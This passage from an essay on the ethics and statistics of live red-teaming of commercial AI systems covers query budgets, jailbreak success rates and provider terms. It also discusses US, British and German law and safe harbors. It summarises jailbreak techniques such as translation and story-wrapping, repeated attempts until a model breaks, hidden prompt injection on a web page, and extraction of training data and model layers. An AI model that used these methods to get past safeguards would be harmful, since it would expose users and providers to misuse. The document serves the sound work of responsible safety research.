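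Erdem chose 100 runs per model based on cost and time rather than a calculation like this one. The margin of error was about ten percentage points for rates near 50%. He recommends at least 30 runs for future studies, which gives a margin of about 18 points but is enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 35% of the time.

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. Suppose a researcher sends ten dangerous requests ten times each, and the model always answers five of them and always refuses the other five. He has learned no more from a hundred attempts than he would have from ten, and he would have learned more by sending a hundred different requests.

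Guerra and colleagues faced a version of this problem when testing whether AI search tools repeat false web pages. They analysed 504 answers, nine for each of 56 pages. Differences between pages accounted for nearly 37% of the variation that the factors they studied didn't explain. Adding pages would have helped more than asking more questions about the same ones, but every new page would have put another false claim on the web, so they accepted a less precise result. They could rule out that a sceptical question halves the odds of a false answer, but not that it has a smaller effect.

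Running more attempts also can't correct a mistake in how researchers count successes, and it can make the wrong figure look more precise. Erdem's software recorded the overload errors as refusals, so an early draft of his paper reported that Claude had refused in 42% of runs. When he checked the logs, he found no refusals.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger discrepancy when they tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three models. One kind, which translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. For one of the tested models, 31 of 50 replies were just the request translated back into English. Researchers should therefore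 check their scoring on a few dozen replies before they spend the rest of their budget.

### Trying until it breaks

Some researchers set no limit on attempts. They keep changing or resending a prompt until it works, and then report that they broke the model. But almost any model will break eventually. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 95% after 300. Someone who reads only that the model broke can't tell whether it fails on every attempt or on one in a hundred.

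Reporting the number of attempts helps less than one might expect. If a researcher stops at the first success and estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, occasional lucky early successes will greatly inflate the average estimate. When the true rate is 1%, the estimate will average about 4.7%.

The number of attempts can determine which attack looks more dangerous. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a jailbreak that rewrites the request did 32 percentage points better than one that wraps it in a story. When they limited each attack to five replies per request, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse than the story attack, though the limit also meant changing how the rewriting attack searched.

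People who test this way can reasonably argue that real attackers don't stop after 96 attempts either. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, without any jailbreak. By the stricter standard, it answered none of them when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful. Some of these may be scoring mistakes, since the scorer had 100 chances to be wrong about each request. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe.

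That experiment took 5,000 requests and burdened no provider, because the researchers ran the model themselves. Someone testing a commercial model can usually make do with a modest number of requests, estimating the success rate per attempt and calculating from it what a persistent attacker would achieve. That calculation works only if repeated attempts are roughly independent. If the success rate is too low to detect with that many requests, the tester should ask the provider to run a larger test or agree to one.

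### Limits that researchers have set

Researchers who do limit their queries often do so to save money or time. In *CREST-Search*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) looked for innocent-seeming questions that lead AI search tools to cite harmful pages. While building their question set, they revised each question up to ten times, stopping once it worked. Allowing ten rounds instead of one raised the success rate for questions about harassment from 34.6% to 73.8%. They discuss the limit as a trade-off between better results and higher costs.

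They then asked each of four commercial search models the same 1,500 questions three times, for a total of 18,000 requests. In their ethics statement, they stress the controlled setting and their aim of making these tools safer, but they don't justify the number of requests. They could have defended most of it, because they compared 15 combinations of topic and method, and 100 questions for each gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Asking each question three times is harder to defend, since repeats add less information than new questions.

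*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) lists its limited query budget as a weakness. It may well be one if it left the main question unanswered, but if a team has calculated how many attempts it needs, stopping there is not a weakness. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), which evaluates a defence against harmful requests, presents restraint as an ethical choice, stating that the researchers sent commercial APIs only as many queries as the evaluation needed. Such a statement is most useful when it includes the number of queries and the calculation behind it, so that a reviewer can check it.

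*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples of a query cap with reasons, though the study was not an attack. It compared chatbots' answers with those from the matching APIs. The researchers sent at most 150 queries in any three hours, and paused for two hours whenever a provider limited them, to respect the providers' limits and avoid setting off bot-detection systems.

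This cap limits how fast queries are sent, which protects other customers from delays, but it doesn't limit the total. The researchers reduced the total by replacing the 28,659 questions in six standard tests with a published selection of the 858 most informative. With five repeats on seven systems, that cut the number of chatbot queries from about a million to about 30,000. They did this to make the study affordable, but it also reduced the load on the providers.

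When ChatGPT temporarily restricted the two accounts Guerra and colleagues were using, they slowed down and sent batches of 40 prompts an hour apart. However, they also questioned the tools every day until the answers became stable, 25 days after the pages went online. The 504 answers they analysed were therefore only a fraction of those they requested, and a full count of a study's queries should include such preliminary rounds.

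Researchers can make a budget binding by registering it, which means making a dated record of it before the work starts. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of how language models search for solutions, registered a budget and stopping rule before the first paid request of each experiment. In one experiment, a $1 limit was checked only before each 30-step run, so a run could start just under the limit and finish over it. Software that counts every request would prevent this.

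Researchers may also discover late in a study that they have collected less data than planned. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which also involved no attacks, the team had calculated that 23 versions of language models would be enough but tested fewer, and noticed only after one of their main tests had found no effect. Before collecting more data, they wrote down exactly what they would add. They planned to stop once the study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect they had specified, regardless of the results so far. An attack study can make up a shortfall in the same way, with a stopping rule set in advance, instead of continuing until an attack succeeds.

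### Handling harmful outputs

A jailbreak that works half the time will produce about 48 harmful replies in 96 attempts. Researchers can avoid some of these by using stand-ins, which are requests that the model refuses for the same reason as dangerous ones but whose answers would hurt nobody. For example, they could ask how to make a poison that doesn't exist. The drawback, as with other harmless payloads, is that a model may be stricter about real requests. Researchers can check how well the stand-ins work by comparing them with a few real requests on a model they run themselves.

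Researchers can also study refusals instead of compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines how models word their refusals. Its 200 unsafe requests came from existing collections so that the researchers wouldn't have to write new ones. The people who classified the replies still had to read about unsafe topics, and the paper describes their exposure as "limited but not eliminated".

If a test produces harmful text, the researchers may not need to keep it. The stricter scoring that Nguyen and colleagues used records whether the model refused, how specific the reply was and how convincing it was. A program could save those three scores and delete the reply, but then nobody could check the scores. That is a serious loss, because two scoring methods can give very different results. A reasonable compromise is to keep a random sample of replies in encrypted storage and set a date for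 deleting the sample.

*ASCII Attack* (2026) stored all the replies it obtained on a university computing system and didn't publish them, because many contained usable harmful detail. It ran ten of its eleven target models itself, but sent a sample of the replies to Anthropic's API for scoring, which it describes as within Anthropic's usage policy. Anyone who uses an outside company's model to score harmful text gives that company a copy, and its safety staff may think a customer is collecting dangerous instructions. Telling the company first would be courteous and prudent.

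Researchers also have to decide what to release. *ASCII Attack* replaces dangerous details in its published examples with placeholders and offers its prompt templates only on request. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* argues that it raises no further concerns about misuse because everything it tested had already appeared elsewhere. That is true of each attack separately, but a comparison that identifies the most effective ones saves an attacker the trouble of trying them all.

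Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. They found that researchers had not widely adopted harm minimisation, a well-established practice in computer security. The common methods they list include limiting what is published and not doing the study at all.

Someone usually has to read some of the model's output. For *Verifying Intent and Harm*, two authors did this themselves, knowing what to expect. This spares paid workers who might not feel able to refuse, although a junior author may feel the same pressure. Readers should be free to stop without giving a reason. By the budget formula, a person needs to read only 96 replies to measure an automatic scorer's error rate to within ten points, even if the study produced thousands.

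### When use becomes misuse

Misuse of API access means using it beyond the purpose the provider granted it for. This isn't quite the same as breaking the provider's terms, and whether those terms bind a researcher is a separate question. Misuse also doesn't require harm, just as someone who borrows a car to drive to hospital and then takes it on holiday has misused it even if he returns it undamaged.

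The simplest case of misuse involves research credits. Suppose a provider gives a university team $5,000 in credits to study jailbreaks, and a student spends the last $2,000 generating data for a start-up. This is misuse because the provider agreed to pay for safety research, not for the start-up, even though nobody is hurt and the provider had already written off the money. Using the credits for a different safety study is less clear, and the team can settle it by asking the provider. The team also shouldn't run extra attacks just because the credits would otherwise expire.

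Researchers can keep purposes apart more easily if each project has its own API key, the code that identifies a customer to the provider. The *Visible but Not Avoided* team shared a key with other projects, and one of their runs stopped after 179 of about 2,484 planned requests because the key had reached its spending limit. They did nothing wrong, and the only consequence for them was an unfinished run. But if a shared key holds research credits, it is hard to show which project spent them.

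Opening a new account after a ban is a clearer case of misuse, because the ban withdraws access for every purpose. Using a colleague's account to continue the same tests is no better.

A provider could ban a researcher by mistake or to silence a critic. Even then, the researcher can appeal, continue on a model he runs himself, or publish his findings and disclose the ban. If he believes the public interest requires him to keep testing the live system, he should at least do so under his own name and tell the provider, as someone who breaks a rule on principle would. If he uses a new identity, the provider can't distinguish him from the attackers the ban was meant to stop.

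Having several accounts becomes misuse when the purpose is to get more requests than the provider would allow one customer. Wang and colleagues created eleven new anonymous accounts across three providers to check whether their results held up when the five repeats didn't all come from one account, and they slowed down when a provider limited them. Their wish to avoid bot detection is a little awkward because purpose matters there too. Sending fewer requests is considerate if the aim is to avoid burdening the provider, but may not be if the aim is to avoid being noticed.

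Researchers can also misuse access after their last request by keeping extracted data. A team may have a good reason to extract private data briefly to prove that it is possible. But if the team keeps the data and later uses it for another paper, it does so without giving the provider or the people in the data any say.

### Two extraction studies

Two teams with several members in common extracted confidential material from OpenAI's models, but they handled it differently. Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission first. They wanted to recover part of a model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every word or word fragment it might produce next. They also wanted to learn the layer's width, which OpenAI kept secret and which gives a clue to the size of the whole model.

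The number of queries the researchers needed depended on the width of the model's last layer, which they were trying to measure. A model may produce 100,000 scores at a time, but if its last layer is 2,048 numbers wide, all of those scores are combinations of 2,048 underlying numbers. After slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of scores, each further set is a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this happens reveals the width. The APIs gave out only a few scores per query, so the query totals ran into the millions.

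The team tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. They recovered the width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were right. They published the widths of the three oldest models, which OpenAI had since retired, and withheld the other two at its request. Their results table shows that they extracted the complete layer from only two small models. For the other three, they estimated the cost at up to $8,000 but didn't extract the layer, to protect the models. However, one sentence in the paper suggests that they extracted it from all five. Afterwards they deleted all the data from the attack.

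Asking for permission gave OpenAI influence over which models the researchers could attack and what they could publish. The withheld numbers seem a small loss, because another company can defend itself without knowing them. The bigger problem is that few researchers could get the same permission. Most of this team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, but a doctoral student who sent a provider the same request might never get an answer.

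The other team had published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) about four months earlier. They found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and repeat text it had memorised in training. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including the contact details of dozens of people. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. Nasr and colleagues report notifying OpenAI of the flaw, whereas Carlini and colleagues report getting approval before they extracted anything.

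The stakes were also different. The numbers in a model's last layer belong to a company, which could decide for itself whether to permit the attack. The memorised passages included personal data about people who did not know the study existed, and OpenAI could not have given permission on their behalf.

They collected much more than the handful of passages needed to prove the flaw, because they also wanted to know how often the replies contained personal data. They examined 15,000 replies and found memorised personal data in about 2,500, or 16.9%. By the formula above, that percentage is accurate to within 0.6 points. With 384 replies, it would have been accurate to within five points, and about 65 replies would have contained personal data. That would probably have been precise enough, since readers are unlikely to find 17% alarming but 12% reassuring.

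Another reason Nasr and colleagues collected so many passages was to estimate how much ChatGPT had memorised in total. The 10,000 they collected were more than their other question required, but far too few for this estimate. On an open model, they had needed 500 million before their estimate stabilised, and they warned readers not to rely on the result for ChatGPT.

It does count in favour of Nasr and colleagues that they found the passages by matching replies against text already on the public web, so they weren't revealing secrets. A team could also use this matching to avoid keeping personal data, by recording where each passage appears in the public collection and deleting its own copy. Other researchers could still check the result. Nasr and colleagues instead printed the 100 longest passages in an appendix, and nobody can now withdraw them.

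Since then, OpenAI and Google have both changed their APIs to make the last-layer attack harder or more expensive, and the models in both studies are long out of date. Some researchers now avoid the problem by not testing live systems. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proposes a way to measure the risk that an outsider could extract training data, and tests it only on public models and datasets. This approach exposes no private data and requires nobody's permission. But it would not have found the flaw in ChatGPT, which had looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model until Nasr and colleagues attacked the live system.

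## Provider terms, the law and permission to test

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to attack its models, so OpenAI had little basis to complain that they had broken its rules. But a company's permission doesn't make a test lawful everywhere or fair to other people. People discussing live testing often confuse four questions: whether a test is lawful, whether it breaches a contract, whether the provider has permitted it, and whether it is right.

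The researcher with the bin page breaks the law if his test violates a statute, such as one on computer misuse, and he breaches a contract if he has accepted terms that forbid hidden instructions. The provider may exempt the test from those terms, perhaps by admitting him to a research programme. Even with that permission, the test may be wrong, because the provider can't agree to a false price on the residents' behalf.

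A researcher can also breach a provider's terms without clearly wronging anyone. For example, a researcher might write a script that asks a chatbot one question a minute, to check that it gives people the right emergency phone numbers, even though the provider's contract forbids scripts. According to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

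Computer-misuse laws usually prohibit using a computer without authority, so a provider's permission can make an otherwise criminal act lawful.

### What providers forbid

Provider terms are the contract and usage policies that a user accepts to use a service or its API. They change often. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses such documents, OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November. Google's (2026) general terms date from 30 July and cover its search engine, so they would apply if the researcher tried the bin page on Google's AI search. Some rules on automated use are in separate consumer documents, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

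| Company | Getting round safeguards | Automated use | Who can get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids it, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbids automatic extraction of output under its consumer terms; has separate terms for the API | Specific partners, case by case |
| Anthropic | Forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" | Allows consumers to automate only with an API key or explicit permission | Anyone it authorises beforehand |
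| Google | Forbids jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Forbids automated access that ignores instructions such as robots.txt | People in its own safety and bug testing programmes |

OpenAI's policy lists "unsolicited safety testing" among threats to people's safety, alongside harassment and weapons development. It also permits research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided nobody uses the results to train a rival model. A benchmark that measures how often a model gives dangerous advice is both an evaluation and a safety test. The policy doesn't define "unsolicited", so a cautious researcher would ask OpenAI before running one.

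Google's rules are also hard to reconcile. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to bypass safety filters, but adds that Google may make exceptions for scientific purposes or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Google mentioned academic and journalistic uses when it announced this wording. Its newer general terms make an exception only for its own testing programmes, but they also give priority to service-specific terms in a conflict. A researcher could argue that the older, more generous policy applies, but Google would still decide whether to make an exception.

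Microsoft requires people who use its Copilot chatbot to act lawfully, respect others' rights and follow the code of conduct in its general services agreement. The latest version of that agreement took effect on 30 September 2026, according to a summary from Microsoft (2026). In 2023, the company added a ban on scraping data from its AI services. A researcher therefore has to read at least two documents, and should save the versions in force on the day of the test.

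The rules on automation matter most to researchers who study chatbots through the interface the public uses. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked chatbots far more questions than would be practical to type by hand. Anthropic's consumer terms require explicit permission to use a script to do this through the chat window. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also restricted API customers, forbidding them to bypass rate limits or safety measures.

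Researchers can also breach the terms of a company they aren't testing. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to mislead others by impersonating real organisations, or to seed the sources AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin. Someone who asked Anthropic's model Claude to write the fake council page could breach both rules, even if the target was Google's search engine. Anthropic also forbids using its products to find flaws in other people's systems without the owner's permission, or to get round other platforms' terms. It allows security research on systems the user owns, which is another advantage of a replica.

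### What a breach can cost

Providers usually respond to a breach by closing the account. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including prompt injection attempts. Under its general terms, it can delete a whole Google Account for a serious or repeated breach, so a researcher who tests from an everyday account could lose years of email. Google promises advance notice where reasonably possible. Anthropic may warn a user or slow an account down before closing it.

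Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined how seven developers treated outside researchers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The team knew of account suspensions during public-interest work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The image company Midjourney suspended the most. An artist who showed that its model could reproduce copyrighted images lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds to people it suspended, and it blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

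Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Google and Anthropic now offer appeals too. This is an improvement, but each appeal still goes to the company that closed the account.

The threat of suspension affects research even when no company carries it out. Longpre et al. described colleagues who waited for someone else to go first, or who chose milder attacks than the ones that worried them most. This evidence came from informal conversations among people who had decided to do such research, so it leaves out anyone deterred altogether by providers' terms and may understate the problem.

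A breach can also make the researcher or their university liable for costs. Individuals who accept Anthropic's consumer terms agree to cover its losses from any breach. Google and OpenAI ask organisations, but not individuals, to cover claims that third parties bring over a breach. A student can easily accept such terms for a university without telling its lawyers, although Google requires an authorised representative to accept them.

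A year of successful jailbreaks is not evidence that a provider permits them, although researchers sometimes take comfort from rare enforcement. Longpre and colleagues thought that OpenAI was often lax about enforcement in 2024, but both OpenAI and Google state that they keep their rights even if they don't act on a breach at once.

### Do terms bind a researcher morally?

The simplest reason for researchers to follow a provider's terms is that they agreed to them in exchange for using the service. The provider also pays for the computing time they use and for the staff who investigate what they do. Other customers rely on the rules too. If a researcher evades a rate limit and slows down someone else's chatbot, that customer has a fair complaint, even if the resulting paper is useful.

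This is a weak promise, though, because nobody negotiated the terms and hardly anybody reads them. Google treats people as having agreed to its terms if they use its services, even when they aren't signed in. An ordinary customer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular product is safe can't learn that by testing another.

Some terms could also shield a company from criticism. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report that Claude gives bad medical advice might harm Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic invites users to report harmful answers, so it may never use the clause against such a report, but the wording could allow it. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, read literally, covers any safety test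 the company chooses not to commission.

If a carmaker's sales contract forbade crash tests, few people would think a safety institute had wronged the carmaker by running one. Drivers have a strong interest in the result, and the carmaker shouldn't decide whether they get it. The comparison is imperfect because the institute wrecks a car it has bought, while a live test runs on the provider's machines, which other customers are also using.

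How much weight a provider's term deserves depends largely on whom it protects. A rate limit protects other customers, and a ban on fake accounts protects people whom those accounts would mislead. A researcher who breaks either term needs a reason that the people it protects could accept. A ban on embarrassing the company protects only the company, whose interest will usually be outweighed by the public's interest in a widely used product. A ban on jailbreaks is harder to judge because it deters both criminals and people who would report the flaw.

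Google's terms give other users no legal right to enforce them, so a resident who read a false bin price couldn't sue the researcher for breaking his contract with Google. The resident's moral complaint is about the false price, and it would be just as strong if the terms had allowed hidden instructions.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers decide which terms deserve respect, and they may conclude that every inconvenient term serves only the provider. As a check, they can ask whether they would accept every other research group breaking the same term for the same reason. One team's jailbreaks are a small burden, but if a thousand teams did the same, their traffic could hide a real attack. Researchers should also ask whether they need to break the term at all. Longpre and colleagues noted that many researchers worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download the models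 and attack them without risking an account.

### Should a paper admit the breach?

USENIX's 2025 guidelines asked authors whose experiments violated terms of service to discuss the justification in the paper. For 2026, USENIX instead required authors to have at least evaluated their risks in violating the terms and concluded that doing so was appropriate in their circumstances. Reviewers would still find a justification helpful, but authors may omit some or all of the details.

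The newer rule protects researchers, because a paper that explains which terms its authors broke is an admission the provider could use to close their accounts or sue them. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account has the most to lose. The 2026 clause refers authors to the guidance on team members' wellbeing, under which junior people should be free to make the decision that is right for them.

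But researchers can evaluate their own risks without justifying a breach of a provider's terms. A careful team can burden a provider heavily while running little risk itself. If a paper doesn't give the reasons for a breach, later researchers can't tell whether it was necessary or merely convenient. Readers would still have some information, since the same guidelines require authors to justify any experiment on a live system and describe the harms that remained.

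Authors could instead explain the breach fully to reviewers, who must keep submissions confidential, and shorten the explanation for publication. That confidentiality is less reassuring if a reviewer works for the provider. USENIX's list of conflicts of interest covers ties to the authors and their funders, but doesn't mention employment at a company whose product the paper attacks.

USENIX recommends an ethics appendix for its 2027 conference but no longer requires one, and it refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, also adopted the 2026 ethics policy, so the clause that lets authors stay silent will probably influence papers beyond the conference it was written for.

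### US law after *Van Buren*

A US provider that wanted to sue a researcher would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and it allows civil suits as well as prosecutions.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. His reason for using the database was irrelevant, because the test was whether he was allowed into that part of the computer, which the court compared to a gate being up or down.

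A researcher with a valid account who sends a chatbot a prompt designed to trick it seems to have authorized access, even if the provider's terms forbid that use. However, the court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can. It is also unclear whether a safety filter counts as such a barrier or just limits what the chatbot will write. Extracting other people's private data looks much more like unauthorized access than getting a chatbot to swear does.

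A ban weakens the researcher's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company no longer had authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. That decision predates *Van Buren*, but an explicit order to leave seems to count as a closed gate on any reading of that case. A banned researcher who opens another account may therefore be breaking the law as well as misusing the service.

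Another part of the Act, which *Van Buren* did not address, covers people who intentionally damage a computer by sending it a program, code or command. It is unclear whether a sentence hidden on a web page counts as a command just because an AI agent follows it. The question matters less when the payload is harmless, since a meaningless word in an answer is hard to describe as damage.

In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone and must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

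The policy helps protect careful researchers from federal prosecution, but it doesn't stop a company from suing or bind state prosecutors. A later administration could also withdraw it without asking Congress. Much AI research isn't about security in the usual sense, so the policy may not cover, for example, a test of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men.

### Copyright law and the request for an exemption

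Researchers have worried that defeating an AI system's safeguards might break US copyright law even if they copy nothing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and software is a copyrighted work.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years. Researchers petitioned for one that would let them study bias and other problems in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had found that the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mainly from the providers' terms and enforcement rather than from section 1201.

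Researchers got no exemption, but the reasoning suggests that much ordinary testing doesn't break section 1201 in the first place. They still lack a clear rule for harder cases. An existing exemption for security research covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it applies to somebody else's computer only with the owner's authorisation. Hosted AI models run on the provider's computers, so researchers need the provider's permission to use this exemption. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027, and supporters would do well to present cases in which section 1201 itself, rather than a provider's terms, prevented a study.

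### Reform in Britain and Germany

A researcher who tried the bin page in Britain would have to consider the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for research in the public interest. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it hasn't consented, so a provider's permission matters a great deal legally. *Van Buren* wouldn't help the researcher because it interprets an American statute.

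In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws while observing certain safeguards. The announcement itself gives researchers no legal protection, so they need to check that the defence is in force and covers AI systems before relying on it.

Germany's justice ministry published a more specific proposal in November 2024. Under the draft, access to protected data would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, and needed the access to find it. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and the draft went no further. The parties that formed the next government promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

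The German draft would have made necessity a legal condition. A researcher who could have learned the same thing from a replica might not have met it. The draft dealt with access to data, so it wouldn't have settled whether someone may publish a false council page.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. When Longpre and colleagues surveyed AI companies in 2024, several had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as flaws that let someone break into another person's account. They generally didn't cover jailbreaks or tests of whether a model would produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

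Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost their account. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and bring no claims under the computer-fraud or copyright statutes. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeals process, and restore any account it had closed by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might harm its interests.

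In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covered, avoid disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, tell the company immediately, and delete their copies. Under that last condition, Nasr and colleagues could hardly have measured how often ChatGPT revealed personal data.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous, and the 2026 ban on unsolicited safety testing hasn't made it clearer. OpenAI invites people to report security flaws and publishes rules for doing so. That public invitation arguably makes any test within those rules solicited, but a researcher would be wise to have OpenAI confirm that in writing.

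In response to the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues argued that the protection would depend on what people did, not who they were. A person who sold stolen data or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection when a court or investigator later examined their conduct, so the law would deter criminals as much as before.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because a criminal using a false name gains little from a promise that applies only to people prepared to explain themselves in court. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor. A company that sees a burst of requests for poison recipes has to decide within minutes whether to block the account, and finding out whether the user is a researcher may take too long.

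Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that trusted universities or non-profits vet their own researchers in advance. These institutions would give researchers API access that the company could trace back to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. As an example, they cited the University of Michigan, which manages researchers' access to Meta's social media data. This could work for a university team, but an independent researcher like the artist whom Midjourney banned might find no institution willing to take responsibility for him.

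Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research. In 2025 many researchers from the same circle published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focused more on what happens to the findings. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes at AI companies that accept reports on a wide range of problems and protect the people who send them, and a way to pass reports to every company a flaw might affect. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a promise of protection from one company covers only part of the research.

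In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes where firms pay outsiders to find flaws, published a safe harbor specifically for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that the safe harbor was meant to build on earlier efforts such as the Justice Department's policy.

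A standard text saves companies from writing their own and researchers from interpreting a different one for each company. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the text's success, since it offers the text to its customers. The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If an AI search engine runs on another company's model, the search company can't promise that the model's owner won't object. The announcement also contains no explicit promise about account suspensions, though an exemption from the terms would remove the usual reason for them.

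No standard text can remove every doubt about good faith. In its guidance on security research, HackerOne gives extortion as a clear example of bad faith and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If researchers and the company disagree afterwards, both should look to common practice in security research. AI testing is newer, and testers still disagree about basic matters such as how many jailbreaks are too many.

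### Letting companies choose their critics

Some companies run access programmes through which researchers can apply to do work that the terms would otherwise forbid. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners, for the approved use only, after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. Anthropic runs verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Safeguards* help pages also include a page on a bounty programme for model safety flaws.

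These programmes handle people who falsely claim to be researchers better than a general safe harbor can, because the company knows who is testing before the requests arrive. It can give the researchers a separate copy of the model, or tell its security staff to expect odd prompts. If the company also asks applicants how they will keep test content away from other users, those users are safer too.

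The drawback is that a company gets to choose its critics. It can favour people it knows, turn down a project likely to embarrass it, or not reply. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Some applicants never heard back. That impression was not based on a count of applications, but companies could easily settle the matter by publishing how many people applied, how many they accepted and why they refused the rest.

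The researchers a company approves to test its system may do honest work and still leave a misleading picture. If the company admits ten teams that study jailbreaks and none that study whether its chatbot harms lonely teenagers, every published result can be correct while the public learns nothing about the teenagers. An approved team may also soften its conclusions to improve its chances of being approved again next year.

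Independent selection would help, but only if the company couldn't pick the selectors. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal would achieve little if companies worked with a few institutions and left out the more critical ones. A researcher whom a company refuses has much the same options as one it bans, and he can also study answers that volunteers have received in ordinary use. If he can't answer his question in any of these ways, the refusal may strengthen his case for a small live test, but he still has to meet the same conditions regarding bystanders.

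## When an attack study should stop, and what is owed afterwards

Whether or not a provider has approved a live test, the researcher has to know when to end it. A stopping rule is a condition, written down before the study, on which testing ends. Unlike a query budget, it can end a study while most of the planned requests are still unsent. It should cover at least five situations:

1. The researchers have answered their question.
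2. Personal data or another user's session appears in the results.
3. The test affects people or systems outside the plan.
4. The provider or a community objects.
5. Other work has made the result redundant.

Researchers can find a respectable argument for continuing in each of these situations, especially after months of preparation. Writing the stopping rule in advance lets them weigh that argument before they have a reason to favor it.

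### Forty attacks instead of four hundred

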